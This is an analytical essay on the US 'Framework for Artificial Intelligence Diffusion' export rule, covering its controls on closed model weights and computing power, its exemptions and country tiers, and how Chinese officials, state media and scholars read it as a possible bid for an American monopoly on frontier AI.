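# How Chinese officials and analysts read the AI diffusion rule's controls on model weights and computing power

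## What did the rule control, and what reasons did it give?

The AI diffusion rule, formally the "Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion", was a United States export regulation on advanced AI chips and the most capable AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces export controls within the US Commerce Department, issued it in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, and withdrew it four months later under President Trump. BIS defended the rule largely as a protection against weapons, cyberattacks and other misuse of AI. Many commentators in China saw it as a way to reserve frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day, for the United States, with safety as the pretext. Whether this "monopoly charge" holds depends a good deal on the details of the rule, such as which models BIS did not control and which countries' companies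 did not need a licence.

Before the diffusion rule, American export controls on AI had dealt with hardware. In October 2022 BIS restricted the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China, and it tightened those restrictions in 2023 and 2024. The diffusion rule extended the chip controls to the whole world. It also added a control on the models themselves, which *The Parting Blow*, a note on the rule by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, describes as the first ever.

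### Weights, open and closed models, and training compute

The control on models applied to their weights. An AI model, such as the one behind a chatbot, is a program that runs the user's input through a very long series of mathematical operations, and the weights are the numbers that set how much each operation counts. A new model's weights are meaningless, and so is its output. In training, the developer feeds the model large amounts of data, measures how far its outputs are from what they should be, and adjusts the weights slightly, repeating this until the outputs are useful. The finished weights are stored as a file, and anyone with the file and enough chips to run it can use the model without the developer's help or knowledge. Chinese official statements usually call the weights "model parameters".

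The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) singled out the weights because the other parts of a model are easier to get. The text of the rule, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), explains that a model's design and supporting code are often public or open to reverse engineering. Producing the weights of an advanced model, however, requires thousands of advanced chips running for several months or more.

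The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights on servers it controls. Customers use the model through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests and receive answers. The developer can monitor what customers do, refuse dangerous requests and cut off accounts. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download and cannot take them back.

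BIS judged which models were advanced enough to control by their training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. It set the threshold at 10^26 operations and gave an example of how to count them. In a simple model with N weights, passing one piece of training data forward takes one multiplication and one addition per weight, or 2N operations. Passing the error back to work out the corrections takes another 4N. Training on D pieces of data therefore takes 6 × N × D operations. In a language model the pieces are tokens (words or fragments of words), so by this formula a model with one trillion weights reaches 10^26 operations after roughly 17 trillion tokens.

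The method of counting operations also made it harder to stay below the threshold by training a small model on text written by a large one. If more than ten percent of the training operations used unpublished data from a single other model, the developer had to add to its total the operations that generated the data. If that other model was closed, the developer also had to add the operations used to train it.

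### The control, step by step

BIS added an entry to the Commerce Control List, the catalogue of goods, software and technology that need a licence for some or all destinations. The entry, Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 4E091, covered the parameters of any AI model trained with 10^26 operations or more. BIS defined a parameter as any value learned during training. The operation count included fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a finished model to a particular purpose, but not collecting and sorting the data.

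The rule also required a BIS licence, unless an exception applied, to send such weights to any country, to send them on from one foreign country to another, or to hand them over within a foreign country. BIS's explanation is not quite consistent about how officials would review applications. One passage applies a presumption of denial, meaning that officials start from a refusal and the applicant has to change their minds, to every application for weights. Another sets out a presumption of approval for a list of allied destinations. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an unofficial plain-text copy, reproduces the operative article, which ties the presumption of denial to recipients with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent company's headquarters, outside the listed destinations, and this seems the better reading.

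American export law also treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export. BIS exempted releases to permanent regular employees of firms headquartered in the United States or a listed ally, whatever their nationality. The rule therefore did not require a licence for a Chinese researcher with a permanent job at an American laboratory to keep working with the weights.

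The most important exception was License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization. It let firms headquartered in the United States or one of eighteen allied destinations receive controlled weights without a licence and store them almost anywhere, provided that the storage site met certain security conditions. Even these firms could not use it to store weights in China, Macau or countries under a US arms embargo. An American laboratory serving customers in Brazil, for example, could put its weights in its own data centre there, or in one owned by a Japanese company, without applying to BIS. If a Brazilian company wanted to hold the same weights, the laboratory had to apply for a licence, and BIS would probably refuse.

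BIS controlled weights made outside the United States as well as those made there. It did this through a foreign direct product rule, which puts foreign-made goods under US jurisdiction when their makers used American technology. Such a rule usually covers chips from a factory that uses American machines. For weights, BIS treated the data centre as the factory and the chips as a major component of it. If a developer outside the United States trained a closed model above the threshold on chips subject to US controls, the resulting weights were also subject to US controls, whatever their destination. They remained so even if the developer later trained the model further on other chips.

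This part of the rule reached furthest. As written, it covered a Chinese company that trained such a model on controlled chips, whether in Malaysia or in China, and then wanted to send the weights to a third country. It is unclear how BIS would have enforced this against a company with no presence in the United States. BIS argued that many foreign developers were already using chips made with American technology to train advanced models, or planned to, and that dangerous weights are equally dangerous wherever they are produced.

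Cloud computing left a gap in the controls, because companies can rent computing power from a provider instead of buying chips (export lawyers call this infrastructure as a service). Suppose the American subsidiary of a Chinese group rents chips in Virginia, trains a controlled model on them and receives the weights there. Nothing has left the country, but the parent company in China could have the file within minutes. BIS therefore added a "red flag" to its list of warning signs that exporters should look into. A provider that helped to train a controlled model for a customer headquartered outside the allied destinations was to ask whether the customer meant to export the model. If so, the provider had to apply for a licence or tell the customer to do so before the export. Providers could still rent computing power to foreign firms, but one that helped to train such a model without asking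 risked liability for aiding a violation.

BIS placed no new restriction on the ordinary use of models through apps and APIs. The rule did not stop people in a country whose companies could not obtain a model's weights from querying the model. BIS presented this as the rule's central bargain, in which foreigners would get the benefits of advanced models while the weights stayed in a limited number of guarded places.

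### The two exemptions

BIS left all published weights outside the control. American export regulations do not cover information that its owner has made public, and the note to ECCN 4E091 applied that principle to models. The note also exempted anyone who trained a published model further, unless the extra training exceeded both 2.5 × 10^25 operations and a quarter of a reference total set out in the entry. (BIS's explanatory text gives 2 × 10^25 for the same limit, apparently a slip.) Similarly, nothing in the data-centre conditions prevented a developer from deliberately publishing weights.

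The exemption for open-weight models seems odd at first, given the stated dangers, because terrorists can download these models too. BIS gave two reasons for it. First, it knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and government experts judged the best open models to be weaker than the best closed ones. Second, it thought that the benefits of open publication outweighed the risks for now. Small research groups could study the safety of open models and defences against cyberattack, and small companies could build specialised products such as translation software. Closed weights didn't offer such wide benefits, because only the developer, partners who had negotiated access, and thieves could use them. The argument is coherent, but it depends on open models remaining weaker than closed ones. BIS said that it would keep monitoring the risks of open models and consider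 what action to take if those risks grew.

The other exemption covered closed models weaker than the best open one, even if they were trained with more than 10^26 operations. The reasoning was that nobody has a motive to steal a weaker model when anyone can download a better one for free. BIS based the cutoff on the number of operations a developer would need, using the most efficient published methods, to match the most advanced open model on a combination of widely used benchmarks (standard tests of ability). The rule did not control closed models trained with fewer operations than that.

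The threshold for needing a licence could in effect rise. If someone had released an open model so good that matching it would take 3 × 10^26 operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would no longer have needed a licence. The note did not limit the comparison to American open models, so a strong enough open release from a Chinese laboratory would have loosened the American control. BIS specified that the threshold should not fall as training methods became more efficient. Exporters could classify their own models, relying on guidance from BIS or on technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, or they could ask BIS to decide.

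### Three groups of countries

The rule sorted the world into three groups, which another law firm's summary, Covington's *US Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework Limiting the Diffusion of* (2025), calls tiers. The weights control applied to each tier as follows.

| Group | Members | Closed weights above the line |
|---|---|---|
| United States and listed allies | United States, Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan, United Kingdom | Firms headquartered here needed no licence if they met the security conditions |
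| Everyone else | All countries in neither of the other groups, among them India, Brazil, Poland, Singapore and Saudi Arabia | Local firms faced a presumption of denial; firms from the first group could store weights here |
| Arms-embargoed countries and Macau | China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and nineteen others, plus Macau | Presumption of denial; no exception, even for firms from the first group |

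BIS gave two criteria for including a country on the list of allies. Its government had to have measures to stop advanced technology from leaking to third parties, and the country had to have an "ecosystem" in which firms would use advanced AI to further the security and foreign policy interests shared by the United States and its partners. A country could fail the second without posing any danger of theft.

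For chips, the rule treated the middle group of countries much more like the allies than like China, since its members could buy considerable amounts. For weights, it treated them almost the same as China. An Indian company and a Chinese company that applied to hold the weights of a controlled American model would both have faced a presumption of denial, though an American, French or Japanese firm could keep the weights in India but not in China. That BIS put most of the world's companies on the same footing is evidence against describing the weights control as aimed only at China.

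Besides controlling weights, BIS imposed quotas on the computing power that most countries in the middle group could import. It also set security conditions that large data centres abroad had to meet to receive more chips or store controlled weights.

### The dangers BIS named

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in its announcement, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion of Advanced Artificial* (2025), that malicious actors might use better models to develop chemical or biological weapons, mount powerful cyberattacks, and violate human rights, for instance through mass surveillance. The rule goes into more detail and adds military and intelligence uses. It relies on the annual threat assessment that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence published in February 2024 and an April 2024 Department of Homeland Security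 report on AI and weapons of mass destruction.

BIS worried that AI models could help people without specialist training produce chemical or biological weapons cheaply. A model trained on data about chemical compounds or biological sequences could supply laboratory procedures and help a beginner troubleshoot them. BIS also wrote of AI agents (programs that act on computer systems by themselves) capable of advanced cyberattacks.

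The military danger differs in that it concerns governments. BIS repeated its 2022 finding that certain foreign armed forces and intelligence services would use advanced AI for faster and more accurate planning and logistics, and in autonomous systems for electronic warfare, radar, signals intelligence and jamming. BIS said they would also use AI to process huge amounts of data to track and monitor citizens. It named China in the passages on chips, recalling that the 2022 controls aimed to limit China's capabilities in military modernisation, weapons design and surveillance. BIS also referred to reports that Chinese companies had used foreign subsidiaries to buy controlled chips, and said the risk of such diversion was even greater with model weights.

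One reason the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave for controlling model weights was that anyone who holds them can more easily remove the safeguards developers build in, such as a chatbot's refusal to help with a nerve agent. That person can also keep the model permanently, beyond the developer's reach, and can instantly copy the file and send it anywhere. BIS therefore concluded that even one leak could do extreme damage, for example if a terrorist organisation gained permanent access to everything a model could do. It also argued that if the strongest weights spread slowly and in stages, governments and developers could study each generation of models and prepare protections before the files were everywhere.

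BIS's account of how leaked weights become dangerous is sound, but its evidence for how dangerous the models were is weaker. It relied on assessments by government agencies and on a judgement that the next generation of models, trained with 10^26 operations, would significantly lower the barriers to threatening activities. It cited no test of any particular model. This is common in export control, where officials act on forecasts and much of the evidence is secret, but it left readers abroad with little they could check.

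BIS grouped these dangers all under national security, though they call for different controls. A government worried only about terrorists with pathogens would want to keep a dangerous model's weights from careless holders of every nationality. If it were worried about a rival's army, it would want to deny that rival the weights, however careful the rival was. The rule pursued both aims, and BIS also named preserving American technological leadership as a security interest. A reader could therefore accept everything BIS said about biological weapons and still doubt that they explained the whole design.

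### From issue to withdrawal

BIS announced the rule on 13 January 2025, and it took legal effect the same day. The Federal Register, the US government's official gazette, published it on 15 January. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply, and until 15 January 2026 to meet some of the security conditions for data centres. On 13 May 2025, two days before the first deadline, the Trump administration announced it would withdraw the rule. BIS told its enforcement officials not to enforce the rule and said it would issue a replacement, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) reported.

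No exporter ever had to obtain a licence for model weights under the diffusion rule. With no approvals or refusals to examine, nobody can show whether BIS would have been generous to Indian or Brazilian firms, or whether the control would have kept any weights from the users it was meant to exclude. The Chinese readings can be judged only against the rule's text and what American officials did later.

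The formal repeal took much longer than the announcement. The Federal Register's record of the rule, Bureau of Industry and Security (2025), links it to a planned regulation titled "Rescinding: Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion". Yet a copy of the export regulations on CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces them, still contained a passage from the rule telling licence applicants how to add up the computing power of their chips when the site last checked for updates on 26 August 2026. For practical purposes, the rule was withdrawn in May 2025, since BIS stopped enforcing it, but at least some of its wording apparently remained in the regulations.

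### Who speaks in China, and with what weight

Chinese comments on the rule come from people in very different positions, so a quotation is hard to interpret without knowing who said it. Ministries speak for the state. The Ministry of Commerce's statements matter most in this field because it runs China's export controls and can follow a statement with countermeasures. Foreign Ministry spokespeople answer reporters' questions on most working days, often in stock phrases. Their answers establish the official line but seldom reveal what anyone in government thinks of a particular clause.

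State think tanks are further removed from the government. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), in Beijing, is widely understood to have ties to the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. Articles that its researchers publish under their own names are good evidence of arguments made by people close to the security services, but they do not commit the government to anything.

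The China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID) works under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and deals more with industry than with strategy. 赛迪智库's *人工智能扩散框架* (2025) is an abridged Chinese translation of the diffusion rule by CCID's think tank. Its distribution list includes the ministry's leaders and departments, local industry authorities, research bodies and trade associations. The translation is dated 19 May 2025, six days after the Trump administration announced the rule's withdrawal, which the translator's introductory note does not mention. The note is dry and makes no mention of monopoly or pretext. It describes the rule as an effort to strengthen American control over advanced chips and AI models and to build an ecosystem that the United States and its allies can trust. The translator hopes the translation will be useful to Chinese government departments.

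The translator also cut parts of BIS's explanation. The Chinese text keeps the list of dangers, including the passages on chemical and biological weapons, but omits the sentence about safeguards being easier to remove for someone who holds the weights. It also drops the assurance that access through APIs would face no new restrictions. Without BIS's reasons for sparing open models, the text goes from the remark that developers guard their closed models closely straight to a "therefore" and the decision not to control open ones, which does not follow. The presumption of denial for weights, perhaps the harshest feature of the control, is missing as well. Some of these omissions make the rule look less justified and others make it look milder, so they seem to be ordinary shortening. Still, an official who knew the rule only from this version would have had an incomplete idea of the safety case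 and of the control's severity.

Some scholars at university institutes, such as Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, advise officials and meet American counterparts in unofficial dialogues. They can acknowledge more freely than a ministry that an American worry may be real, but they speak only for themselves.

State media outlets differ in how closely they reflect official policy. People's Daily is the newspaper of the Communist Party's Central Committee and Xinhua is the state news agency, so a prominent commentary in either has normally passed political review. Global Times belongs to the People's Daily group but is more combative, and its English edition is written for foreigners. It shows which opinions the authorities are content to see published, and these may differ from policy.

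The commercial press includes the business magazine Caixin, technology sites such as 36Kr, and the nationalist website Guancha. These outlets have to attract readers and are often the best place to learn what Chinese chip buyers and AI companies feared from a rule. They also work under censorship, so if they publish little dissent on a sensitive question, that is weak evidence that everybody agrees.

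Legal scholars and practising lawyers carry the least political weight, but they are the most likely to have read the regulation's articles and notes line by line. Lawyers who advise Chinese companies on compliance also have clients who lose money if the reading is wrong. A careful legal commentary can be a better guide than a spokesperson's statement to whether an interpretation fits the text, though it is a much worse guide to what Beijing will do next.

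## What did the Chinese government and state media say in January 2025?

China's Commerce and Foreign Ministries responded to the rule within about a day. The Commerce Ministry treated it as an abuse of trade policy, and the Foreign Ministry said its real purpose was to keep other countries from developing. Neither addressed what BIS had said about weapons, cyberattacks and misuse. Only the Commerce Ministry mentioned model weights, and it did so once.

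### The Commerce Ministry, 13 January

A Commerce Ministry spokesperson issued a statement before midnight in Beijing on the day BIS announced the rule. Global Times published a full English version in *China firmly opposes US new AI export control rules* (2025). The spokesperson said the rule tightened controls on "AI chips, model parameters, and other related items" and obstructed third parties engaged in normal trade with China. The spokesperson also said it expanded "long-arm jurisdiction", Beijing's usual term for applying American law to people and goods abroad.

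The first two points are accurate, but the point about third parties is less precise. A Malaysian data centre would have needed a licence to pass controlled weights to a Chinese customer, but the rule mainly restricted what countries like Malaysia could buy from the United States, not their trade with China.

The spokesperson also cited American critics, saying that US technology companies and industry groups had complained that the government was acting hastily, without enough discussion, and over-regulating AI, and that the Biden administration had ignored them. This was a fair account of the industry's mood, but some of these companies had the opposite fear to Beijing's. Ken Glueck, an executive vice president of the software company Oracle, whom Global Times quoted in the same article, predicted that the rule would hand most of the world market for AI and its chips to Chinese competitors.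 His argument is that the rule was foolish, which does not support the claim that it was unfair to China.

The ministry then accused Washington of "generalization of the concept of national security", abuse of export controls, and a blatant violation of multilateral trade rules. The Foreign Ministry's translators prefer "overstretching" to "generalization", and accusing a government of overstretching national security implies that some security restrictions are legitimate. The ministry did not explain where the limit lies or name the trade rule it accused Washington of breaking. It ended by citing damage to trade, innovation and companies worldwide, including American ones, and promised "necessary measures" but did not announce any.

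### The Foreign Ministry, 14 January

Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun took a question on the rule at the next day's press conference. According to the ministry's English transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on January 14, 2025* (2025), he referred to the Commerce Ministry's reply and then repeated its accusations in stronger words. He said the United States was turning trade and technology into political weapons and abusing export controls to "maliciously suppress China".

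Guo then made an argument that the Commerce Ministry had not made. He said AI was a common asset of humanity and should not become a game for rich countries. The United States, he said, had split the world into tiers to maintain its "supremacy", giving access to countries close to it and barring the rest. He said the "real purpose" was to deprive developing countries, including China, of the right to make their own progress. He also spoke of fears of a new technological Cold War and closed with a list of China's diplomatic efforts on AI.

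BIS did sort countries into three groups, partly by how well their interests matched Washington's, but "barring" is too strong for the chip controls. According to the White House's fact sheet on the rule, *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), each country in the middle group could buy up to 50,000 advanced graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that do most AI training), and companies that met security conditions could buy more. Guo did not mention weights, but his description fits the control on them much better, because companies from the middle group faced a presumption of denial under that control.

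His contrast between rich and developing countries is only partly accurate. The listed allies were all rich, but so were some countries in the middle group, such as Singapore and Israel.

The charge of supremacy had some support in the White House fact sheet, which called it essential that "the world's AI runs on American rails" and praised one provision for "keeping frontier training at home". These phrases supported Guo's argument better than anything he cited, but neither ministry quoted them.

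### How much attention the weights received

The phrase "model parameters" appears once in the Commerce Ministry's statement and not at all in Guo's answer. It also appears once each in Xinhua's *China firmly opposes US restrictions on AI exports* (2025) and a front-page article in China Daily, the main state newspaper in English, both times in the ministry's sentence. Neither article explains the term. Another China Daily article, *China voices opposition to US new export rules* (Mo, 2025), described the measures only as rules on chips used for AI.

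The likely reason is commercial. Chinese companies wanted foreign chips in large numbers, but American developers of closed models did not usually give their weights to Chinese customers, so the new weights control took away little that anyone in China had. Whatever the reason, the January statements are weak evidence of how Beijing read the weights control. The phrase "maliciously suppress" described the whole package of controls, which officials and reporters presented as mostly about chips.

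### The experts in the state press

*US export control on AI tech draws criticism* (Fan, 2025), a front-page article in China Daily, quoted two Chinese experts. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of International Trade and Economic Cooperation, a think tank under the Commerce Ministry, said the restrictions would deal a heavy blow to the global AI industry because China and the United States lead it. Zhou thought the aim was further decoupling from China in high technology, and expected the measures to slow American progress in AI as well. Xiang Ligang, the head of a telecom industry association, argued that the controls would push Chinese companies to invest more in research and make their own breakthroughs. Xiang thought the attempt to contain China would fail and backfire in the long run.

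Global Times reported similar opinions in *China lambasts Biden administration's new AI rules* (Wang and Zhang, 2025). Lü Xiang of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences said that American companies such as Nvidia would suffer because the Chinese market is enormous. Hu Ming, a manager at a Chinese data company, called the restrictions a "futile attempt". Both conceded that the restrictions might slow China down for a while. Ma Jihua, a telecom analyst, was more optimistic, saying that Chinese operators and some computing centres already used almost nothing but domestic chips. That claim is hard to reconcile with reports, cited by BIS, that Chinese companies were buying controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries. Wang and Zhang's own example of Chinese progress is also doubtful, because they credited the chipmaker Phytium with selling over ten million GPUs and, in the same sentence, called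 the products CPUs, the general-purpose processors found in any computer.

Hu and Lü held that the controls would do China some harm now and strengthen its chip industry later. These claims are consistent, but they are little evidence of American motives, since a policy can backfire whatever its purpose. Ma came closest to an argument about motive, saying that US policymakers believed other countries could never catch up if America withheld its best chips. Ma gave no evidence that they believed this, and said nothing about models.

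In *Ministry slams latest US trade restrictions* (Wang, 2025), Zhu Feng, dean of the School of International Studies at Nanjing University, said the outgoing administration seemed to want a lasting anti-China framework that President Trump would keep. Zhu was speaking of a series of late measures, which also covered car software and drones. Trump's administration dropped the diffusion rule within four months.

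### Where the vocabulary came from

Much of the official language predated the rule. Guo took the remark about a game for the rich from Xi Jinping's November 2024 speech to the G20 summit, which Beijing Municipal Government (2024) published in English.

The objection to technological monopoly goes back at least to October 2023. Xi announced China's Global AI Governance Initiative, a statement of principles, on 18 October, the day after Washington tightened its chip controls. Global Times' *China launches Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) immediately contrasted the initiative with the American restrictions, which it described as "aimed at preserving its hegemony". In the official English text, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), China opposes both forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries' AI and disrupting the global supply chain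 "through technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures".

The Chinese text is harsher than the translation. It uses 恶意 ("maliciously") twice, once about obstructing other countries' AI and once about cutting the supply chain, and the translators left it out both times. Neither version names the United States.

In both languages, the 2023 passage describes a country using a monopoly it already has on some technology (技术垄断 in Chinese) to put up barriers against others. That fits the chip controls reasonably well, because they worked only as long as China could not get equivalent chips elsewhere. The charge against the diffusion rule is that monopoly is the goal, so quoting the 2023 passage as an early version of that charge stretches it somewhat.

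Chinese officials first responded to the idea of controlling models in May 2024. Reuters reported that the Commerce Department was considering limits on exports of closed models, possibly with a threshold based on training compute (Taipei Times, 2024). A source then expected the controls to target only Russia, China, North Korea and Iran, a far narrower plan than the worldwide licence requirement of January 2025. The report attributed the plan to worries among researchers inside and outside government that adversaries could use the models for cyberattacks or to create biological weapons. The Chinese embassy called the move a "typical act of economic coercion and unilateral bullying".

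On 10 May 2024, Reuters asked the Foreign Ministry about a related bill in Congress that would have made it easier to control exports of AI models, and mentioned lawmakers' argument that American technology might get into the wrong hands. Lin Jian, the ministry's spokesperson, answered that economic cooperation benefits both countries and that mixing trade with politics disrupts supply chains (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on May 10, 2024*, 2024). Lin said the United States should stop its "technological blockade and restriction against China". The answer did not mention AI models and could have applied equally to chips or machine tools.

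### No reply on weapons and misuse

The White House had named the same dangers as BIS and added that "countries of concern", a term that covered China, were already using AI, including American-made AI, for such purposes. In their January statements, neither ministry denied this serious accusation or asked for proof.

The Commerce Ministry came closest to disputing the security rationale on 15 January, when it complained that Washington had justified a series of trade restrictions by "so-called national security concerns", but it gave no reason for dismissing those concerns. In May 2024 Lin had said that the United States had long cited security risks without producing evidence, though this was about Chinese companies on an American trade blacklist, not about models. The ministries could have made a similar complaint about the diffusion rule with some justification, because BIS had cited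 no test of any particular model.

State media reported some of the American reasoning. Global Times' *China hits back at US crackdown against tech industries* (2024) quoted the worry about cyberattacks and "potent biological weapons", then moved on to Lin's remarks about decoupling without rebutting it. The CCID translation later gave Chinese officials a much fuller account of the dangers BIS had named, also without a rebuttal.

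Beijing also acknowledges that AI can be misused. In the 2023 initiative, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs called on countries to work together against the malicious use of AI by terrorists, extremists and organised criminals, and to test AI systems according to their level of risk. The ministry also called for making AI technologies available "under open-source terms", but did not address what should happen if terrorists use an openly released model. ChinaTalk's *Beijing's Vision of Global AI Governance*, an analysis in a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, describes the initiative as similar to British and American proposals on safety, but also as a way for Beijing to protect its own access to AI.

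The ministries could have drawn on this text to acknowledge the danger and argue that countries should deal with it jointly, instead of leaving it to American licensing officers. They did not make that argument in January 2025. Both were responding briefly to a trade measure, one of them on the night it came out, so the omission does not show that they had no answer or that they privately accepted the American case.

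### Suppression, hegemony and monopoly

"Suppression" and "hegemony" are standing terms in Chinese official writing about the United States. A February 2023 Foreign Ministry report, available as China Daily's *US Hegemony and Its Perils* (2023), has a chapter titled "Technological Hegemony -- Monopoly and Suppression". In January 2025 Guo accused Washington of suppression and of seeking "supremacy" ("hegemony" in Mo's translation), but neither ministry used the word "monopoly".

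Suppression, dominance and monopoly are different accusations. The United States could suppress China's AI industry even if France and Japan built models as good as America's. It could also keep a dominant position over other countries even if companies in allied countries held copies of its best weights. The monopoly charge is true only if the United States is using a pretext and keeping the best models in American hands. BIS's exception for companies from eighteen allied destinations therefore counts against the monopoly charge but has little bearing on the other two.

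By referring to the "real purpose," Guo implied that the stated reasons were not the true ones, which is part of the monopoly charge. But he described the hidden aim as denying progress to developing countries, which is not quite the same as keeping the best models in American hands. Analysts, not the ministries, made the specific argument about closed weights.

Officials kept using the older phrases after the rule was gone. When the Commerce Ministry opened an anti-dumping investigation into American chips in September 2025, its spokesperson again complained of overstretched national security, long-arm jurisdiction and malicious suppression (*MOFCOM Spokesperson's Remarks on China's Initiation of an Anti-Dumping Investigation*). Xi was still objecting to "overstretching" in July 2026, according to Ng and Chan's *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI* (2026). Xinhua did use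 "monopoly" in a June 2026 headline, *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation*, but Mao Ning, the spokesperson it was reporting on, had said that AI is "not the exclusive domain of major countries", a group that includes China.

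## Why was the control on closed model weights read as a bid for monopoly?

The control on closed model weights is easy to read as a bid for an American monopoly on frontier AI, because BIS treated American technological leadership as a national security need and let only companies from the United States and eighteen allied destinations receive the strongest closed models without a licence. But while the rule stood, from January to May 2025, Chinese commentators wrote mostly about chips, and it is hard to find one who made the monopoly charge about weights.

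### What Chinese commentators wrote about weights

Caixin Global's *China Was Ready for Biden’s 11th-Hour Tech Export Rules* (2025), published on 24 January, is typical. Its opening summary of the rule describes licences for high-performance chips but doesn't mention the models. CISS (2025), a digest of foreign commentary from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, gave a little more detail. It summarised an article by the American political scientist Michael Horowitz and listed the licence for closed weights as the last of four main points, after the grouping of countries, the limits on training sites and chips, and the closing of loopholes in cloud services. It wrongly described the threshold as an amount of training data. It also repeated Horowitz's explanation that the policy was meant to support American companies' lead and restrict China's access, without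 adding any accusation.

Zhu (2025) reported in China Daily's *US' AI export curbs dubbed unworkable* that experts thought the controls on models and chips would work against Washington's stated goals of protecting national security and keeping its lead in AI. This criticism takes those goals at face value, so it does not accuse anyone of hiding a motive.

In May 2025 CICIR, a Beijing think tank with ties to the Ministry of State Security, published a broader theory of American policy. *The U.S. Enters the Trump 2.0 Era of AI Containment Against China* (2025), translated by the newsletter Sinocism, sums up the policy as "open source" and "diversion", apparently a play on managing a river rather than a reference to open-weight models. "Open source" means spreading American technology as widely as possible, and "diversion" means reducing China's influence over AI worldwide. The complaint that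 America spreads its AI too eagerly is nearly the opposite of the complaint that it hoards AI, but the two are compatible because America can let others use its models widely without handing over the models themselves. BIS offered foreigners much the same arrangement, with API access for most and the weights for few.

Lu Chuanying, a professor at Tongji University in Shanghai, and Cai Yue, a doctoral student there, published the closest Chinese text to the monopoly charge in October 2025, five months after the rule's withdrawal. In *特朗普 2.0 时期中美人工智能博弈的新阶段*, an article on the new stage of US-China AI rivalry under Trump, Lu and Cai (2025) argue that Washington once wanted to stay ahead of China but now wants to lock in the gap. In their view, a relative lead was enough while China was a generation behind. Once Chinese models performed about as well, they argue, the United States needed blockades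 and a monopoly on resources to build a barrier that China could not cross. They use the terms "compute monopoly" (算力垄断) and "weight blockade" (权重封锁).

In Lu and Cai's account, the monopoly is over computing power, and the United States builds it with Japan, South Korea and Taiwan by restricting exports of chips and chipmaking machines. They write that the Commerce Department began requiring licences for model weights, cloud computing and advanced algorithms in March 2025 to cut China off from outside training resources. They cite no document for this, and the date looks like a mistake, because the department's Bureau of Industry and Security had introduced the weights control in January, under Biden.

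Lu and Cai also direct their criticism at the Trump administration, not the Biden administration, which wrote the diffusion rule. They credit Biden's administration with pursuing both technological advantage and AI safety, and think Trump's policy openly ranks safety below competition. The monopoly charge requires safety to be a pretext, but Lu and Cai, who come closer to making the charge than other Chinese authors, seem to think the Biden administration took safety seriously.

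### The charge as an argument

None of these texts sets out the charge against the weights control step by step. A critic could build it from the rule like this:

- BIS treats American technological leadership as a requirement of national security.
- Only companies from the United States and the listed allies may receive controlled weights without a licence.
- BIS claims control even over weights trained abroad, if the developer used chips subject to American rules.
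- The dangers BIS names would arise with any holder of the weights, yet American companies keep the models.
- Therefore the control exists to reserve frontier AI for the United States, and safety is the pretext.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did cite American leadership in explaining the rule. It opened with the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which national security "requires that the United States maintain its leadership" in science, technology, engineering and manufacturing. It later applied this to AI directly, in a passage that 赛迪智库 kept in its translation, so Chinese officials could read it. BIS named three ways in which the worldwide spread of advanced models affects American interests: exports raise the risk of theft, the benefits of AI depend partly on vetted foreign users having access to chips or models, and American security requires the United States to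 keep its technological lead in the global AI industry.

However, BIS cited leadership in both passages to explain why it was being lenient towards exporters, not to justify withholding anything. It argued that to keep their lead, American developers might need to build large clusters of chips abroad and store their models there, so that they could serve vetted foreign customers well. It quoted the 2018 law when giving companies more time to comply, which it reasoned was the best way to promote American leadership.

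A critic can fairly answer that this leniency is itself suspicious, because American companies could spread their models across most of the world while most foreign companies could not hold a copy. But on that reading, the leadership passage is evidence of a plan to sell American AI everywhere on American terms, which is closer to CICIR's complaint than to the monopoly charge.

### Who could hold the weights

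The claim about listed allies is also accurate, and the rules for data-centre operators support it further. BIS let operators from the middle group of countries apply for validated status, which allowed them to import very large numbers of chips. They had to meet the same three sets of security requirements that applied to any site where an allied company stored controlled weights. Yet under the conditions in AGORA's copy of the rule, validated operators could store such weights outside the allied countries only in facilities that a company from the United States or a listed ally owned or operated. An Indian operator could therefore meet every security requirement and still be barred from storing the weights in a data centre in India that it owned and ran itself, while a Japanese competitor could store them in its own data centre there.

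The difference between the two data centres is the owner's nationality. This could matter for security, because a company answers to its home government, which may demand a file or fail to stop someone from passing it on. But a reader in Delhi or Beijing could reasonably see the distinction as a judgement about political alignment, especially as BIS had made shared foreign policy interests one of its criteria for the list.

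BIS claimed control over weights trained abroad on chips subject to American rules. A Brazilian developer, for example, would have needed Washington's permission to sell a closed model's weights to an Argentine bank, even if no American took part in the deal. This control was very broad, but it did not amount to a monopoly, because the developer could still use its own model, sell access to it through an API, or publish the weights, which would then no longer be controlled.

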